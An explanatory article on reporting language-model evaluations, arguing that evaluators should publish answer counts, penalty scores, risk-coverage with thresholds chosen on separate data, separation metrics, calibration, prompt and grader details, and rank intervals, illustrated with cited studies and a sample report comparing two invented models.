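Readers cannot tell from a model's accuracy alone how much of it comes from guessing, or how well the model's confidence predicts its errors. Evaluators can prevent most of the resulting mistakes by also reporting six other things.

| What to publish | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Counts of right, wrong and abstained answers | Taking a willingness to guess for knowledge |
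| Scores at several penalties, with the rubric stated and unstated | Choosing a model by a penalty that doesn't fit its use |
| A risk-coverage curve, or coverage at a fixed error rate, with the threshold chosen on separate questions | Expecting an error rate that the model will not meet on new questions |
| Separation, apart from AURC | Believing that a model recognises its errors when it only makes fewer of them |
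| The prompt, the source of the confidence score and the grader | Blaming a model for a fault in the test |
| The range of ranks each model could have | Taking luck for a lead |

Few evaluations publish all six. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) reviewed 17 earlier evaluations of decision models, which choose among listed options and return a probability for each. Only three fully measured selective risk with a threshold chosen on separate data, and another four did so in part. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on confidence, where calibration studies usually leave out risk-coverage analysis and studies of selective answering leave out calibration.

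Some companies already report some of the items on this list. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, hallucination rate and net score for AA-Omniscience, and OpenAI has reported right and wrong answers separately for two of its models on SimpleQA. OpenAI also ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that this ranking does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

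### Counts and penalty scores

Readers can calculate the penalty score for their own L, along with coverage and selective risk, from the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Partly right, hedged and unreadable replies need their own counts, because reclassifying them can change the ranking.

Questions that a model should decline also need separate counts. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,000 questions, half of them answerable. Switching GPT-5.6 Luna from no reasoning to high-effort reasoning raised the share of answerable questions it got right from 61% to 77%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 79% to 63%. The share of all questions it handled correctly stayed at about 70%, so that figure alone would have hidden both changes.

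Counts from a run without a rubric reflect only the model's usual caution, so the evaluator should also run the test once for each penalty with the rubric stated. Kalai and colleagues used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which are a sensible set because they cover a wide range of confidence thresholds. Evaluators should choose the penalties before they see any results, so that a developer can't pick one at which its own model leads.

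### Thresholds chosen on separate questions

If an evaluator tries every confidence threshold on the test questions and keeps the one with the highest coverage at a 5% error rate, that threshold overfits those questions. An operator has to set the threshold before the questions arrive, and may get a very different result.

Rafe and Das measured the difference on 2,000 decisions from business workflows, such as whether to pay an invoice. They chose thresholds for a 5% error rate first on the test decisions and then on 1,500 separate decisions. For Qwen and Gemma, the table uses the probabilities the models assigned to the options, not the probabilities they stated in text.

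| Model | Accuracy | Coverage, threshold from the test | Coverage, threshold from separate data | Actual error rate with separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 74.2% | 28% | 38% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.3% | 42% | 41% | 4.9% |
| Jev | 73.2% | 13% | 17% | 5.8% |
| Kev-9B | 71.2% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| Nimble-9B | 68.5% | 20% | 16% | 4.7% |

Jev and Kev-9B look interchangeable when the threshold is chosen on the test data. When the threshold was fixed in advance on separate data, Kev-9B's coverage fell from 12% to 2%, or from about 240 decisions to about 40, because the threshold was too strict. Gemma's threshold was too loose, so its coverage rose but its error rate exceeded the 5% target by more than two points. Evaluators should therefore publish the actual error rate next to the coverage.

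Choosing a threshold on separate data does not guarantee its error rate on new questions. Rafe and Das also tried a stricter method, Learn-then-Test. They listed 50 candidate thresholds in advance, used the separate data to test statistically whether each one kept the error rate within 5%, and chose the lowest threshold that passed. This gives at least 90% confidence that the error rate on similar new questions stays within 5%.

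This guarantee greatly reduces coverage. On CLINC-150, a set of virtual assistant requests that have 150 possible meanings, Jev's coverage fell from 93% to 53%, and its actual error rate was only 0.9%. Kev-9B's coverage fell from 61% to zero, because none of the candidate thresholds passed the test. More data for choosing the threshold would probably recover some of this coverage, since the method has to allow for chance error in a small sample. An operator in medicine might accept the lower coverage, but for sorting customer emails the ordinary threshold is probably good enough.

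### Separation and the dispute over AURC

Since AURC and coverage at a fixed error rate both depend partly on accuracy, separation should be reported as its own number. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, reports AUROC, AURC, selective risk at four coverage levels and calibration error separately. It handles tied confidence scores by averaging over random orders of the tied answers. Such a rule matters even more for language models, since some state a confidence of 100 for nearly every answer.

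Researchers disagree about whether to keep AURC. Traub and colleagues would replace it with AUGRC, which gives less weight to confident errors. Switching to AUGRC often changed the top three of their 13 confidence scores. Chance does not explain these changes, because the rankings under both metrics were stable when Traub and colleagues resampled the test data.

The choice of measure does not always matter. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compared two methods by both measures and reached the same conclusions with each. AURC's heavy weighting of confident errors also suits an operator who plans to accept only the most confident answers and so cares mainly about those errors. But the weighting makes AURC sensitive to a few bad labels, and according to the Pap smear study, AURC can be biased and noisy on small data sets, such as the study's own 917 images.

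Another proposal is to rescale AURC so that accuracy matters less. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses a relative AURC:

relative AURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking) / (AURC of a random ranking − AURC of a perfect ranking)

Relative AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. Model E, from the ten-question example, had an AURC of 0.299, compared with 0.065 for a perfect ranking of its answers and 0.300 for a random one. Its relative AURC is therefore almost 1, which correctly shows that its confidence was useless. Traub and colleagues object that rescaling AURC doesn't change how it weights confident errors.

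AUROC avoids that weighting but cannot replace the curve. Rabanser and Papernot note that a confidence score with a higher AUROC does not always give higher accuracy on the answers kept. It is best to publish the grade and confidence score for every question, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. If an evaluator has room for only two summary figures, AUROC and coverage at a fixed error rate are easier to interpret than either area.

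### Why calibration error is a poor stand-in

Calibration error is a common single measure of the quality of a model's confidence, but it can rank models in nearly the opposite order to their usefulness. On CLINC-150, Rafe and Das measured a calibration error of 0.377 for Kev-9B and 0.031 for the multilingual version of Laya, a much smaller model. Yet Kev-9B was right 85% of the time and could answer 61% of requests at a 5% error rate, while Laya was right 0.5% of the time and could answer none at that error rate.

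Laya's calibration error was low because it was almost always wrong and assigned its answers almost no confidence. The descriptions of the 150 options were too long for it to process. Kev-9B's confidence was too low because its developer had chosen its temperature setting using questions with few options. Without that setting, its calibration error would have been 0.051.

Calibration still matters to users who have no labelled questions for choosing a threshold. At a fixed threshold of 80%, Kev-9B as shipped would have withheld many good answers. Evaluators should therefore also publish calibration error, as a check on whether readers can take the confidence figures literally.

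### The prompt, the confidence score and the grader

A model's coverage can depend heavily on where its confidence scores come from. Rafe and Das asked Qwen3.6-27B to state a probability for each option, and separately read the probabilities it assigned to the options. On the business decisions, its accuracy was 72.5% with the stated probabilities and 73.3% with the assigned ones. But when they chose the thresholds on the test, its coverage at a 5% error rate was 4% with the stated probabilities and 42% with the assigned ones. Jev's coverage was 13%, so whether Qwen ranks above or below Jev depends on which probabilities the evaluator uses.

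Grading can distort accuracy just as badly. On CLINC-150, Qwen had to name its chosen option by a short code, but in 160 of 600 replies it added the option's description after the code. Qwen's accuracy was 68.3% when the grading program could not read these replies and 90.7% when it accepted the longer form. A reader who knew this might still penalise the model for ignoring the format, but would not conclude that it misunderstood a third of the requests.

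### How certain the ranks are

When several models have similar accuracy, chance often determines which one ranks first. Suppose eleven models take a test of 1,000 questions. Ten of them have a true accuracy of 80%, and the best has 81%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the best model's lead. If the measurement errors are independent across models, the best model ranks first only about a quarter of the time, because any of the other ten can score higher by chance.

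*The Leaderboard Lottery* estimated how often the reported winner is truly the best model, using data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The rate ranged from 0% to 58%, depending on the task. The paper therefore lists all the models that could plausibly be the best, with 95% confidence that the true best is among them. These lists contained between 8 and 35 models. Giving each model its own confidence interval would not solve the problem, because the winner is selected for having the highest score among many models.

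An interval for each model's rank gives similar information about every place in the table. To construct one, the evaluator compares the model with every other model and counts those that are significantly better and those that are significantly worse, after correcting for the number of comparisons. If two of ten models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, its interval runs from third to fifth.

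Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, computed rank intervals for 45 models using data from Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, but o3, in second place, could have been anywhere from second to seventh. They also tested the common shortcut of resampling the data many times and recording each model's rank. In simulations where some models were equally good, intervals made this way contained the true rank only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their own method.

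The width of the intervals also depends on what the ranking is supposed to predict. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), the same two researchers compared 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, using 100 versions of the prompt. They could tell all the models apart when they treated every combination of question and prompt as a separate observation. But a user with questions from a new subject needs intervals that treat the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects. Those intervals were wide enough to overlap, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

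Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found the same effect among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro. By a usual statistical standard, the test had too few questions to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs, or six of the nine once the analysis allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject. Huang, Shen and colleagues, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, also found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the leader of Chatbot Arena, an earlier name for Arena.

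Selective rankings of very accurate models are even noisier than the rankings by accuracy or votes in these studies, because they depend on where a few errors fall when answers are ordered by confidence. A model with 95% accuracy makes only 25 errors on 500 questions. If its measured AUROC is 0.80, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.89, which is wider than the 0.72 to 0.79 range that contained most of the leading models on MMLU-Pro. A model with 70% accuracy makes 150 errors on the same test, and its interval is about half as wide.

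Selective risk has the same problem. If the model answers the 250 questions it is most confident about and gets five wrong, its selective risk is 2%, but the true figure could be from about 0.7% to 4.6%. The evaluator would need about 3,000 questions to collect 150 errors from a model with 95% accuracy. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* suggests that its check on models' confidence may need more than 1,000 questions for models above 95% accuracy. Seven of its 20 models had fewer than five answers that were both wrong and withdrawn. The same number of harder questions would produce more errors, but the results might not apply to easy questions.

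A penalty score is an average over questions, so evaluators can compute rank intervals for it the same way as for accuracy. AUROC, AURC and coverage at a fixed error rate are not simple averages, so evaluators can instead resample the questions to estimate the uncertainty of the difference between each pair of models, then count the significant differences. For coverage, they also need to resample the questions used to choose the threshold.

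### One index or several numbers

A reader choosing a model may want a single figure, which is easier to use than six kinds of result. Lei and colleagues offer one that also accounts for some errors being more harmful than others, whereas AURC treats all errors as equal. Their score gives 1 point for a right answer or a correct refusal, subtracts 2 for refusing an answerable question, and subtracts a penalty specific to that question for a wrong answer. Language models set these penalties by comparing four questions at a time and choosing the ones where failure would do the most and the least harm.

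Of the 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 75%, but ranked 14th on the index. Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first with an accuracy of 62%. The main reason is that Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, while Sol declined only 62%. Across all 20, the index has a rank correlation of about 0.18 with accuracy on answerable questions and 0.77 with how often a model declined when it should have.

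So the index mostly reflects how well models decline unanswerable questions, which make up half the test. A user whose questions nearly all have answers should give accuracy more weight. The 2-point penalty for an unnecessary refusal is also a choice. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, this penalty lowers the minimum confidence at which a model should answer from 90% to 70%. Readers need the separate figures to judge whether an index fits their situation, and Lei and colleagues publish theirs.

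Evaluators also disagree about whether to change the main benchmarks or add separate tests. Kalai and colleagues want to add open rubrics to the existing tests because they expect the main accuracy scores to outweigh any separate test. One argument for separate tests is that changing an established benchmark breaks comparisons with older results. Another is that a test designed for the purpose can include questions that models are likely to get wrong. AA-Omniscience shows that such a test can attract attention.

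Evaluators can resolve much of this disagreement by keeping the old questions and prompts and publishing more of the results. Reporting wrong answers and abstentions separately leaves the historical accuracy series unchanged. Evaluators can then add columns for runs with a stated rubric, though they must run the test again for each penalty. Better reporting would not by itself make developers care about the new columns, so it leaves that part of Kalai and colleagues' argument unanswered.

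### A sample report

The following report compares two invented models, J and K, on 2,000 answerable questions. The evaluator chose the confidence thresholds using 1,000 other questions. Coverage and AUROC come from the run in which the rubric called for a best guess and both models answered every question. The last column lists a leader only when the difference is statistically significant.

| Result | J | K | Clear leader |
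|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained, no rubric | 1,420 / 440 / 140 | 1,280 / 180 / 540 | |
| Accuracy, no rubric | 71% | 64% | J |
| Score at L = 1, no rubric | 0.49 | 0.55 | K |
| Score at L = 9, no rubric | −1.27 | −0.17 | K |
| Accuracy, best guess requested | 73% | 74% | None |
| Score at L = 1, rubric stated | 0.51 | 0.56 | K |
| Score at L = 9, rubric stated | −0.18 | 0.16 | K |
| Coverage at a target error rate of 5% | 17% | 40% | K |
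| Actual error rate at that coverage | 5.9% | 4.8% | None |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.85 | K |

Below the table, the evaluator would print the prompts, name the grader and explain that the confidence scores are the token probabilities of each answer.

A wrong answer does little harm in a quiz game. J scores 71% and K 64% on an ordinary leaderboard because K abstains on some questions, but the two are practically equal when the prompt asks for a best guess. A quiz maker who can prompt K to guess can therefore choose whichever model is cheaper or faster. If the prompt can't be changed, J is better, because K overtakes it only when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.54.

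A hospital pharmacist who looks up drug facts may consider a wrong answer nine times as bad as a right answer is good. At that penalty, both models score below zero without a rubric, so the pharmacist would do better to use neither. A rubric that states the penalty raises K's score to 0.16, but J's stays below zero.

An outside threshold works better still for both models. Of every 1,000 questions, K would answer about 400 and get 19 wrong, and J would answer about 170 and get 10 wrong. At L = 9, K would score 0.21 and J would score 0.07. The pharmacist should choose K with the outside threshold, after testing it on real questions from the pharmacy. If 19 wrong answers are still too many, the threshold has to be stricter, and K will answer fewer than 400.
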